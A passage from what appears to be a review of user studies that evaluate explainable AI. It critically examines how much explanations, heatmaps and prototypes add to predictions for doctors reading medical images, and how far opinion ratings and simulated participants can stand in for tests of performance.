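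Other work on text also suggests that people benefit more from evidence they can check than from explanations alone. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while citing sources was associated with less reliance on incorrect ones. But in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), both retrieved passages and explanations from a language model helped people check answers faster without reducing overall accuracy. For answers that combined information into lists or summaries, people were somewhat less accurate with either aid than with the full document, and those given explanations relied more on the AI's answer. Such answers take longer to check, so people may skip the checking when the explanation is fluent.

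## Doctors reading medical images with explained predictions

Most participants in the experiments so far were members of the public, who often couldn't tell whether a label was right. Doctors are trained to look for the disease themselves, so they may be better able to check an explanation. But an accurate prediction can improve a doctor's decisions even without an explanation. To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, several studies had doctors judge images unaided, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and an explanation.

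### Estimating the age of a fetus

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) recruited nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in the UK. Each estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy has advanced) from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. They did this three times, at least 24 hours apart: alone, with a model's prediction, and with an explanation added to the prediction.

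The model predicts gestational age by classification. It is a version of ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with stored patches of training images. The researchers divided the range from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 classes, most about two weeks wide, so the output is a range such as 18–20 weeks. Even if the model always chose the correct class, a user who picked the middle of a 14-day range would be off by 3.5 days on average, assuming the true ages are spread evenly over it.

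Heads of similar age look alike, so the researchers let each prototype count towards several age ranges. They also removed connections with small weights. On average, four prototypes then accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning, up from 42%, so they could show most of it on one screen. Participants saw the highlighted parts of the training images beside the new image and learned to read each match as "this looks like that".

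The task was similar to the participants' daily work, but sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart. They are not trained to judge age by eye, and Nicolson and colleagues point out that this task has no experts. A model therefore had a lot of room to help.

Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days when they worked alone to 15.7 days with the model's prediction (p = 0.008) and 14.3 days with the explanation (p = 0.6). The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its predictions.

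The researchers compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each. The paper also lists how much each participant's error changed between the last two stages, which allows a more suitable paired comparison. In that comparison, the average improvement of 1.4 days has a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days, so the explanations may have helped noticeably or not at all.

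### Appropriate reliance on a numerical estimate

The usual definition of appropriate reliance depends on whether the model's output is right or wrong. An estimate in days has no natural boundary between the two, so Nicolson and colleagues compare the model with the user instead. Let $y$ be the true age, $m$ the model's estimate, $p_1$ the participant's estimate alone, and $p_2$ the participant's estimate after seeing the model's. The participant relied on the model if the new estimate is closer to it:

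$$|p_2 - m| < |p_1 - m|$$

Relying on it was justified if the model was closer to the truth than the participant had been:

$$|m - y| < |p_1 - y|$$

Reliance is appropriate if both conditions hold or neither does. The participant over-relied on the model if only the first holds, and under-relied if only the second does.

Suppose the true age is 200 days, the model estimates 205 and a sonographer says 220. Changing the answer to 210 is appropriate reliance, and staying at 220 is under-reliance. A sonographer who first said 198 and then changed to 203 over-relied on the model, because 198 was closer to the truth than 205.

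This definition treats a move of one day like complete agreement. The researchers therefore also calculated the weight of advice, which measures how far people moved:

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1 - m}$$

For the sonographer who went from 220 to 210, this ratio is 10/15, or 0.67. The average was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.58). Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% of images, which was also not significant (p = 0.3). With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

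This definition depends on hindsight, as the usual one does, and Fok and Weld objected to that. People also score well under it mostly by following this model, which was much more accurate than they were. A model about as accurate as its users would better test whether explanations help people decide when to follow it.

### Differences between participants

When the researchers added explanations, errors fell by 0.2 to 7.1 days for six participants and rose by 0.4 to 4.6 days for four. The smallest changes mean little, because even the two participants whose estimates were within the model's range for every image in both stages had their errors change by up to about a day.

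The larger changes in error often came with changes in how often participants agreed with the model. One participant went from agreeing on 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another went from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This second participant had stopped revealing the model's predictions and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Because the model was so accurate, an explanation could reduce someone's error just by persuading them to agree, even if it taught them nothing about fetal heads. But persuasion can't explain every improvement, since a third participant's error also fell by 7.1 days while they agreed with the model on only about a third of the images.

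People who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error, p = 0.014). Nicolson and colleagues suggest that participants knew when the explanations were helping them, but those who liked the explanations may also have improved because they followed the model more. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit, but a study of ten people could only have detected a very strong relationship.

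The participants' comments suggest why some of them gained nothing. One couldn't understand why some explanations came from completely different gestational ages. Another found that the boxes were often unrelated to the test image and sometimes marked a part of the skull where interference hides the detail from the naked eye. ProtoPNet's matches had also puzzled lay people, and medical training evidently doesn't remove the gap between the network's measure of similarity and the user's.

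### Brain scans with heatmaps

A larger study used a decision that neurosurgeons do face. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to judge from 25 MRI scans whether each brain tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the doctors gave their own judgement, answered again after seeing the model's prediction, and gave a final answer after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap. The researchers had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it reflected the model's decisions most faithfully.

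The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction (p = 0.002), and 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap (p = 0.35 compared with the prediction alone). The model's accuracy on these scans was 88.0%, so the doctors were about as accurate as the model when they had its help.

The prediction changed 44 of the 759 decisions, 36 of them for the better. According to the published counts, doctors switched their answer in 36 of the 94 cases (38%) where they had first disagreed with a correct prediction, but in only eight of the 50 (16%) where they had rightly disagreed with a wrong one. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent before they saw any heatmap.

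The heatmap changed only 13 decisions, improving nine and worsening four. It would be most useful for revealing mistakes that the doctor and the model share. Both were wrong in 47 cases before the heatmap appeared, and the doctor corrected three of them after seeing it. Jin and colleagues explain that the heatmaps included no reasons or descriptions of clinical features to help doctors recognise a wrong prediction. The procedure may also have limited the effect, because the doctors had already answered twice about the same scan and may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

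The doctors also disagreed about the heatmaps. They rated how well each one matched their own judgement on a scale from 0 to 10, and the ratings for a given heatmap typically varied by two and a half to three points around its average. Two thirds of the doctors wanted an explanation for fewer than 30% of the scans, while a fifth wanted one for more than 70%. They were more likely to ask for one when the model disagreed with them, which is also when an explanation can help most.

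### Lesions that a doctor can check

Heatmaps of brain tumours mark an area the doctor has probably already found, but the early signs of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, are tiny and easy to miss. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help with these images. The classifier is a version of BagNet, which scores small patches of an image separately, and a penalty pushes most of the patch scores towards zero. The explanation consists of up to 12 boxes around the patches that contributed most to a diagnosis of retinopathy.

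The boxes usually marked real signs of disease. On 65 images in which ophthalmologists had marked the lesions, 96% of the boxes contained a lesion, although only 78% did for mild disease. Only about 66% of the boxes made by applying Guided Backpropagation to an ordinary ResNet-50 contained one.

Six ophthalmologists judged 60 images in each condition. A third of the images showed healthy eyes, a third mild disease and a third moderate disease. By design, the model was right on 75% of them.

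| Measure | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that explanations were most effective for difficult decisions. They base this on mild disease, where doctors with boxes did significantly better than doctors working alone (p = 0.0003), while doctors with only the prediction did not (p = 0.096). But isolating the effect of the boxes requires comparing doctors with boxes to doctors with only the prediction, and that gain of almost 12 points was not significant (p = 0.13). The result is promising, but a larger study has to confirm it.

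The time saving is clearer (p < 0.0001 compared with the prediction alone). Practice may have contributed if the doctors did the tasks in the order the paper numbers them. But practice alone should also have made them faster in the second task, and it didn't. More likely, the boxes saved time by showing doctors where to look. That fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, because a doctor can enlarge the marked patch and see whether it contains a lesion. A separate program that detected lesions might save just as much time without explaining the classifier.

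Three of the six readers were also authors of the paper, so they knew the method better than an ordinary user would. The researchers report that, in contrast to earlier studies, the model's mistakes didn't make the doctors less accurate. But the model was wrong on only 15 images, which gives 90 decisions in each condition, so a ten-point fall in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.

*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and larger study of the same disease, gives reason for caution. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 images on a five-level scale, either alone, with the model's predicted grades, or with the grades and a heatmap. Seeing both the grades and the heatmap made them more accurate for patients with retinopathy (p < 0.001) but less accurate for patients without it (p = 0.006). The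 second effect is overdiagnosis, since any wrong grade for a healthy eye is a diagnosis of disease. Most of the extra diagnoses were probably mild, because the doctors still correctly cleared 95.5% of patients without moderate or worse disease, compared with 96.6% when they worked alone.

Integrated Gradients, the method behind these heatmaps, highlights something in almost any image, and a highlighted speck on a healthy retina may look like a lesion. Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* presented the study as showing that explanations can increase both accuracy and confidence. But the published abstract states that for most cases the heatmaps with grades were only as effective as the grades alone.

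### How much the explanation adds to the prediction

The four studies used different tasks, models and explanations, but their results follow a similar pattern. In the last row, sensitivity is the share of patients with moderate or worse retinopathy whom the doctors identified.

| Study | Measure | Alone | With prediction | With explanation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolson and colleagues | Average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
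| Jin and colleagues | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Djoumessi and colleagues | Accuracy | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% | 75.0% |
| Sayres and colleagues | Sensitivity | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% | – |

In each study, the prediction alone accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. Researchers who compare unaided doctors only with doctors given an explained prediction would credit the explanation with several times its actual effect.

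The last step brought a small improvement in all four studies, so explanations may have a slight benefit that each study was too small to detect. If sonographers varied as much as these ten did, a study would need about 80 of them to have a good chance of detecting an average gain of 1.4 days.

The fixed order may also help explain the small gains. The sonographers and neurosurgeons always saw the explanation last, after spending more time with each image, which may have helped them. But as the neurosurgeons show, someone who has just committed to an answer may be slow to change it. These effects are opposed, and nobody can tell from the results which was stronger. Researchers could avoid both by giving each doctor different images in each condition and varying the order of the conditions.

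### Confidence without accuracy

An explanation that makes doctors more confident but not more accurate could do harm, because a confident doctor has less reason to ask for a second opinion. The sonographers' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.18 when they worked alone to 3.33 with predictions and 3.39 with explanations. Nicolson and colleagues report the last increase as significant (p = 0.014), although accuracy had not clearly improved.

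The evidence for that increase is weaker than the p-value suggests. The reported p-value for the step from 3.18 to 3.33 is far below 0.001, but with ten people this test can't produce a value below about 0.002. The researchers must therefore have treated the hundreds of ratings as independent, even though each participant gave 65 of them at every stage. Nicolson and colleagues also suggest that some participants may have felt surer simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

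The participants became more confident in their own estimates but did not trust the model more. Their average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 after they saw explanations, a change that was not statistically significant. Their comfort with using such software in their own practice fell from 4.3 at the start of the study to 3.5 at the end (p = 0.046).

The ophthalmologists who used boxes showed the opposite pattern. Their accuracy rose across the three conditions, while their confidence fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.6. Confidence can evidently rise or fall without accuracy doing the same. The most informative comparison is between a doctor's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. Gallée and colleagues made this comparison in a 2024 experiment with six clinicians, described in Ud Din and colleagues' review of studies with clinicians up to November 2025. Explanations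 based on prototypes and named attributes made the clinicians more confident in the model's correct predictions, but also in its incorrect ones.

### Rejecting a prediction because its heatmap looks wrong

Doctors could also use a heatmap as a filter, following the prediction only if the highlighted area makes sense and otherwise ignoring the prediction. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* that radiologists did this when judging ultrasound images of breast lesions. Eight radiologists judged 300 cases alone, then again more than two weeks later with a system called IBUS. IBUS gave them a heatmap, a probability of cancer, and three likely grades on BI-RADS, the standard scale of cancer risk.

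With the system's help, the radiologists detected 74.0% of the cancers instead of 67.9%, and cleared about the same share of benign lesions (83.6% compared with 83.0%). Every radiologist who had the predictions also had the heatmaps, so the study can't show whether the heatmaps contributed to the gain.

The radiologists also rated how much of the relevant area each heatmap covered. Zhong and colleagues write that radiologists changed their grades only when they thought the heatmap focused on relevant regions, and they interpret this as selective and correct use of the model. That claim is too strong, because the appendix describes a few changes in cases where the heatmap covered less than half of the area. Each radiologist also rated more than 70% of the heatmaps as covering at least half, so most changes would have fallen in that group even if the radiologists had ignored the heatmaps.

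Individual cases in the appendix show how unreliable it can be to filter predictions by whether the heatmap looks right. For four lesions, the prediction was correct, but all eight radiologists thought the heatmap was in the wrong place. Three or four of them still changed their diagnosis to match the prediction. In another case, the system correctly identified a cancer, but seven of the eight thought its heatmap was wrong, and seven kept their diagnosis of a benign lesion. Rejecting the prediction worked better for a lesion that the system wrongly called malignant, where six thought the heatmap was wrong and six kept the correct diagnosis.

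These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the filter succeeds. To find out, researchers would have to test whether predictions with plausible heatmaps are more accurate than those with implausible ones. If the two groups were about equally accurate, a doctor who rejected predictions because of strange heatmaps would discard correct and incorrect ones at about the same rate.

### The wider clinical evidence

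The 2026 review by Ud Din and colleagues covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these, 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer. The reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and eight as low. (These figures add up to 52, so the review apparently counted one study twice.) Under their criteria, any study with fewer than ten clinicians counts as high risk, and a study needs at least 20 to count as low risk. The studies of the ophthalmologists' boxes and the breast ultrasound system would therefore both count as high risk.

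Of the 34 studies that directly measured effects on decisions, the reviewers classify 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative. These counts make explanations look more useful than they are. One of the 23 is the study of neurosurgeons, which the reviewers list as an improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from the prediction, and the reviewers acknowledge elsewhere that the heatmap added no significant benefit. Any other study that compared an explained prediction with no AI would also mix the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction.

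The reviewers' search also required words such as "survey" or "questionnaire", which may have excluded experiments that measured only performance. The 2019 and 2025 retinopathy studies are missing from the review.

The studies with a low risk of bias are less encouraging. Besides the neurosurgeon study, they include an experiment by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025), in which 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer were less accurate with more detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the AI. They also include a 2020 emergency department trial by Carlile and colleagues, in which 45 physicians saw predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients with suspected COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

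Ud Din and colleagues find more consistent benefits from explanations that use examples, such as counterfactuals and similar cases. Their strongest evidence is the GANterfactual study, but almost none of its participants had experience in health care. The studies with doctors are smaller. In an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, seeing similar past cases raised 16 clinicians' accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians were more accurate when they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis than when they saw the usual single prediction. This resembles the finding that people catch more mistakes when they see birds from several species, since both designs make the user consider an alternative. ProtoPNet's patches are also examples, but they brought the sonographers no clear benefit.

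Doctors most need help when the model is wrong, but only six of the 51 studies were designed to measure whether explanations protect clinicians from incorrect predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both positive results came from Cabitza's group, which had designed its explanations to make doctors think again. In a further experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions about mammograms, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) found that heatmaps, with or without numerical details, didn't reduce the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. The reviewers left this experiment out of their main count because its explanations were made by hand.

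Only four of the 51 studies took place during real patient care or in very similar conditions. The physicians in the COVID-19 study didn't change their diagnoses, but a 2025 three-centre study by Liu and colleagues found that a model with explanations improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over months of use, so nobody knows whether they would learn to read the explanations better or stop looking at them.

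## Opinion ratings and simulated participants as substitutes for tests of performance

Tests of performance take a lot of work. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and excluded more than a third of them, and Jin and colleagues needed 35 neurosurgeons to judge each scan three times. Asking people what they think of a heatmap is much quicker, and the researcher doesn't need to know any correct answers. Many papers on new explanation methods therefore report opinions, or results on a task that people can do without learning anything about the classifier. Other researchers replace the participants with a program.

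Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested two of these shortcuts in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). Participants looked at photographs of meals, with an AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain level. In one experiment, people predicted the AI's judgement from its explanation. In another, they made the judgement themselves with the AI's help. The results of the first task did not predict the results of the second, and people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they decided. A researcher who relied on either shortcut could have chosen the worse explanation for people making decisions. Prediction tests are still useful for developers looking for faults, who do need to predict the model, but a good result on one criterion can't replace a test of another.

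### More trust in a less accurate classifier

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tried to improve heatmaps by changing the classifier instead of the heatmap method. They used plain gradient heatmaps, which often look like scattered noise. For a classifier with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, they show that a small change in the image can change the heatmap $\phi$ only by a limited amount:

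$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \le \sup|H''| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

Here $H''$ measures how quickly the slope of the function $H$ changes. If the slope changes slowly, similar images get similar heatmaps. The researchers therefore looked for ways to train smoother classifiers. One was adversarial training, which uses images that a program has altered to cause mistakes. The other was to add a step that blurs the network's early feature maps.

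The researchers showed heatmaps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw 60 heatmaps, made from 20 images and three classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how far each one gave enough information to understand the decision and how far they trusted the classification. The students also chose the most comprehensible of the three heatmaps for each image. The table includes each classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, which the researchers report separately.

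| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, pictures of clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, small colour photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students put the most trust in a classifier that makes about twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one. It resists deliberate tampering far better, but the heatmaps showed neither this advantage nor the higher error rate. The students' comments suggest that they were judging how the heatmaps looked. They complained of noise in the ordinary classifier's heatmaps, and one praised a smoother heatmap because it "better matches the object".

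Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest and measuring the effect on the output. The scores hardly changed between the ordinary and the blurred classifier, from 0.22 to 0.23 on clothing and from 0.20 to 0.24 on the colour photographs. The students' ratings, however, were more than a point higher for the blurred classifier.

These ratings measure plausibility and don't directly measure any of the three criteria, because no student predicted an output or decided whether a label was right. The trust question would have been much more informative if the researchers had deliberately included images that the classifiers got wrong and checked whether the students trusted those classifications less.

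### Naming the object in a masked photograph

A task with right and wrong answers can still miss the classifier. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, describe a method that rates shapes instead of pixels. The program finds connected regions that are brighter or darker than their surroundings, at many levels of brightness, so that small shapes can lie inside larger ones. It gives each shape a size and a simple name, such as "circle" or "rectangle", and measures its importance by its Shapley value, an idea from game theory:

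$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$M$ is the number of shapes, $S$ is any set of shapes without shape $i$, and $v(S)$ is the class score when the shapes in $S$ are visible and grey covers the rest. The Shapley value of shape $i$ is the average rise in the score from uncovering it, over all possible orders of uncovering the shapes. Suppose a photograph contains a circle and a bar. The score is 1 with both covered, 4 with only the circle visible, 2 with only the bar visible and 7 with both visible. Uncovering the circle adds 3 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 4. The bar adds 1 or 3, so its value is 2. The two values add up to 6, the full rise from 1 to 7.

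In the user study, 43 people looked at 20 photographs from ImageNet. For each one, they first saw a heatmap from one of four methods, next to a copy of the photograph that showed only the region the heatmap ranked highest. They chose the object's class from four options or answered "not sure". They then saw the whole photograph with its label and all four heatmaps, and picked the one or two heatmaps they thought gave the clearest and most accurate explanation.

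People named the object correctly 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP. Two other methods based on Shapley values scored 85.6% and 81.6%. With about 240 trials per method, the gap between the first two could easily be chance. Preferences were much more lopsided, with 60.1% for MorphoSHAP and 15.2% for Grad-CAM, even though MorphoSHAP did not help people name objects more accurately than Grad-CAM did. Prabhakaran and colleagues infer that MorphoSHAP imposed the lowest cognitive load from the fact that people answered fastest with it, but their appendix reports no significant difference in time between the methods.

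The researchers call the naming task forward simulation, which would make it a test of the predictive criterion. But the right answer was the object in the photograph, and participants could find it by recognising what they saw. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful heatmap would uncover a patch of snow, from which nobody could name the animal, while an unfaithful one that uncovered the wolf's face would get a nearly perfect score. So when a classifier is flawed, the heatmap that hides the flaw scores higher on this test. To test prediction, the researchers would need photographs that the classifier gets wrong, and would have to ask for the classifier's label instead of the object's name.

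### Recognising a concept

Concept-based explanations invite a similar test, in which people show that they recognise the concept. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, begin with a language model, which lists visual attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A segmentation program looks for these attributes in photographs. For each attribute, the researchers average the classifier's activations over 100 image segments that show it, do the same for 100 segments that show other attributes, and use the difference between the two averages as the concept's direction. To measure how much concept $k$ matters for class $c$ in a photograph, they cover it and record the relative fall in the class probability:

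$$w_k^c = \frac{p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus k)}{p_c(x)}$$

If covering the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.6, the beak's weight is 0.25.

In the main user study, 58 people saw photographs with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates for the same class. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD, another method that finds concepts automatically. Participants could select up to three candidates, so random guessing would score 20% with one selection and, if any correct selection counted, 60% with three. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the scores themselves. Participants also found more of ConEx's concepts recognisable (70%, compared with 62% for MCD and 50% for ACE), and different people described the same concept in more similar words.

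Recognising a concept is probably necessary for using it to predict a classifier's output, but it isn't sufficient. In a comparable test of CRAFT's concepts, most people could pick out the odd image, but people who studied those concepts did no better than guessing on the foxes. Elisha and colleagues did not ask participants what the classifier would output.

Elisha and colleagues also had people rate ConEx's concepts on a ten-point scale. The averages were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts corresponded to the class. They did not have people rate other methods for comparison, and a faithful explanation may score low on the last measure. The concepts come from a language model's description of the class, and a filter discards those that appear rarely or cover too little of the object. This procedure would probably leave out the snow that the wolf classifier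 relies on. Elisha and colleagues consider it a strength that their explanations exclude spurious correlations, but an explanation should include a spurious correlation when the classifier relies on it.

### Sketches shown for a thirtieth of a second

Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, replaced the heatmap with a line drawing. Their classifier reads facial expressions by first predicting facial movements, such as raised eyebrows. Another program then draws the face with a small number of curved strokes, which it adjusts to minimise

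$$L = -\cos(z_s, z_x) - \lambda_t \cos(z_s, z_y) + \lambda_\kappa\, \kappa(s)$$

$z_s$, $z_x$ and $z_y$ represent the sketch, the photograph and the predicted label in CLIP, a network that places images and text in the same space. The cosines measure their similarity, and $\kappa$ penalises strokes that bend sharply. The middle term pulls the drawing towards the word for the predicted expression. If the classifier mistakes a neutral face for an angry one, the sketch will tend to look a little angrier, whatever caused the mistake. The researchers describe their sketches as plausible rationalisations and don't claim to show the classifier's internal mechanism.

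In a timed experiment, 176 people saw 72 drawings, heatmaps or photographs of faces, mostly for 33 to 167 milliseconds. They then chose one of six expressions and up to three facial movements. An answer was right if it matched the classifier's output. At 33 milliseconds, people matched the predicted expression more often with SketchXplain's drawings than with the photograph itself (p = 0.007). At longer durations, they recalled the facial movements better with SketchXplain's drawings than with the other drawings or with heatmaps, which did worst.

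However, a simple outline also beat the photograph at the shortest duration. A program drew it from the positions of the eyes, mouth and other features, without using the classifier. People can evidently do well on this task by reading a face, which they have practised all their lives. The heatmaps were also at a severe disadvantage because they appeared without the photograph, as coloured blobs on an empty background.

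Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test differs from forward simulation. They asked which expression the drawing conveyed, not what the classifier would do with another face. The experiment therefore shows how fast a picture communicates a label. The researchers did not test whether people could find the classifier's errors, and someone who reads "happy" in a sketch may not know when the classifier is wrong.

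They also interviewed 19 people about faces and ten people without clinical training about skin lesions. The skin study comes closer to the decision criterion because participants had to judge whether a lesion was a melanoma. One said the strokes helped to judge asymmetry, while another found them more complex than a simple outline and slower to understand. Such comments can help a designer improve the drawings. But the study reports no accuracy for these judgements, so its claim that sketches better supported lay diagnosis depends on the ten participants' comments.

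### Training a program on what participants would see

Simulated participants produce answers that a researcher can score, but the answers may not resemble those of people. The 2022 paper *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* calls its simulated participants SimEvals. The researcher records exactly what a participant would see, such as a record and its explanation, and pairs it with the right answer to the question. A machine learning model trains on many such pairs and then answers new questions. If it does no better than a model trained without the explanation, the explanation probably contains little that would help a person.

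The researchers compared the program with people on three tasks, all using tables of data instead of images. In the first, the program predicted a model's output, and the human figures came from Hase and Bansal's experiment. In the second, it judged whether the output would rise if one feature increased. In the third, it detected whether the training data had the average age in place of missing ages. For the last two tasks, the researchers recruited 20 online workers for each condition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; the program's figures are from the runs in which it had the most data.

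| Task | Information | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100 | 81.9 |
| | Anchors | 93.7 | 75.8 |
| | No explanation | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| | No explanation | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| Detect the filled-in ages | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
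| | Predictions only | 67.3 | 40.7 |

(SHAP estimates Shapley values for the features of a record, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature.)

The program identified the explanations that helped people most, including LIME in the second task and SHAP and GAM in the third. It was much less useful for predicting how well people would do. With LIME in the second task, the program was right 92.9% of the time after four examples and almost perfect after 1,000, while people averaged 69.4% after practising on 15. Small differences in the program's accuracy didn't carry over to people either. In the second task, SHAP raised the program's accuracy by about five points, but people did seven points worse with SHAP than with no explanation, though their difference was not significant. Still, an unhelpful explanation may distract or mislead people, while a program can learn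 to ignore it.

The agreement on the first task is also less impressive than it looks. The program saw the explanation for the record whose output it had to predict, while Hase and Bansal hid that explanation from their students. The program's perfect score may therefore reflect leakage of the output through the explanation, and the two tests happened to rank the methods in the same order.

SimEvals are best for ruling out options before an expensive study. For the filled-in ages, a program given SHAP explanations of one record at a time was right 63.2% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 84% with ten records and 99.8% with 100. A researcher who planned to show people a single explanation would learn that it isn't enough to find the fault reliably, however carefully people read it. A high score is much weaker evidence that people will succeed, because they can miss an answer that the explanation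 contains, as most did with the artificial heatmaps of buses and trains.

### An automatic score for single units

For images, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the Tübingen group's earlier task, in which people decide which of two new photographs activates a unit more strongly. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a program makes the choice with a measure of visual similarity that other researchers had fitted to human judgements. For each new photograph $q$, let $d(q)$ be its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If $q_+$ is the right answer and $q_-$ the wrong one, the estimated chance of a right answer is

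$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,[d(q_+)-d(q_-)]}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the choice. If $d$ is 0.3 for the right photograph and 0 for the wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 5, the chance is about 82%. The average over many pairs is the unit's score.

The score correlated well with earlier human results, and the researchers confirmed it in a new experiment with people. They then applied it to more than 70 million units from 835 vision models, too many to test with participants. More accurate models tended to have units with lower scores.

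Unlike SimEvals, this automatic score has direct support from people looking at images. But it can only be as informative as the task it imitates, which rewards general resemblance. It doesn't measure whether anyone could predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, let alone the classifier's label.

### Language models as participants

A language model can take part in a prediction test much as a person would, by reading instructions and examples and then answering. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as simulated users to compare concept-based explanations of text classifiers. The classifiers identified professions from short biographies, emotions from tweets, and whether film reviews were positive or negative. The simulated user received a description of the task and a list of concepts, each represented by the words that activated it most. In most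 versions it also received examples with the classifier's outputs. It then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts, without explanations for those texts.

Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, for about seven dollars. Some datasets and classifiers are harder than others, so they treated each setting as a vote. In each pair of methods, the one that led to better predictions in most shared settings won, and they ranked the methods by pairings won. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT uses to find concepts in images, came first, followed by sparse autoencoders and a third method. Two other methods ranked below giving no explanation.

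Two versions of Gemini 1.5 produced similar rankings, which makes it less likely that the order is specific to one simulator. This agreement doesn't show that people would produce the same order, because language models may share shortcuts. Poché and colleagues concede that there is "no actual proof" of a match with human rankings.

One such shortcut appears in their own results. When the simulated user saw the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference, and Poché and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the concepts. A language model can read a biography that mentions operations and hospitals and answer "surgeon" without considering what the classifier does. Its answer will usually match the classifier's, because the classifier is usually correct. Colin and colleagues had prevented this shortcut in the wolf experiment by balancing correct and wrong labels.

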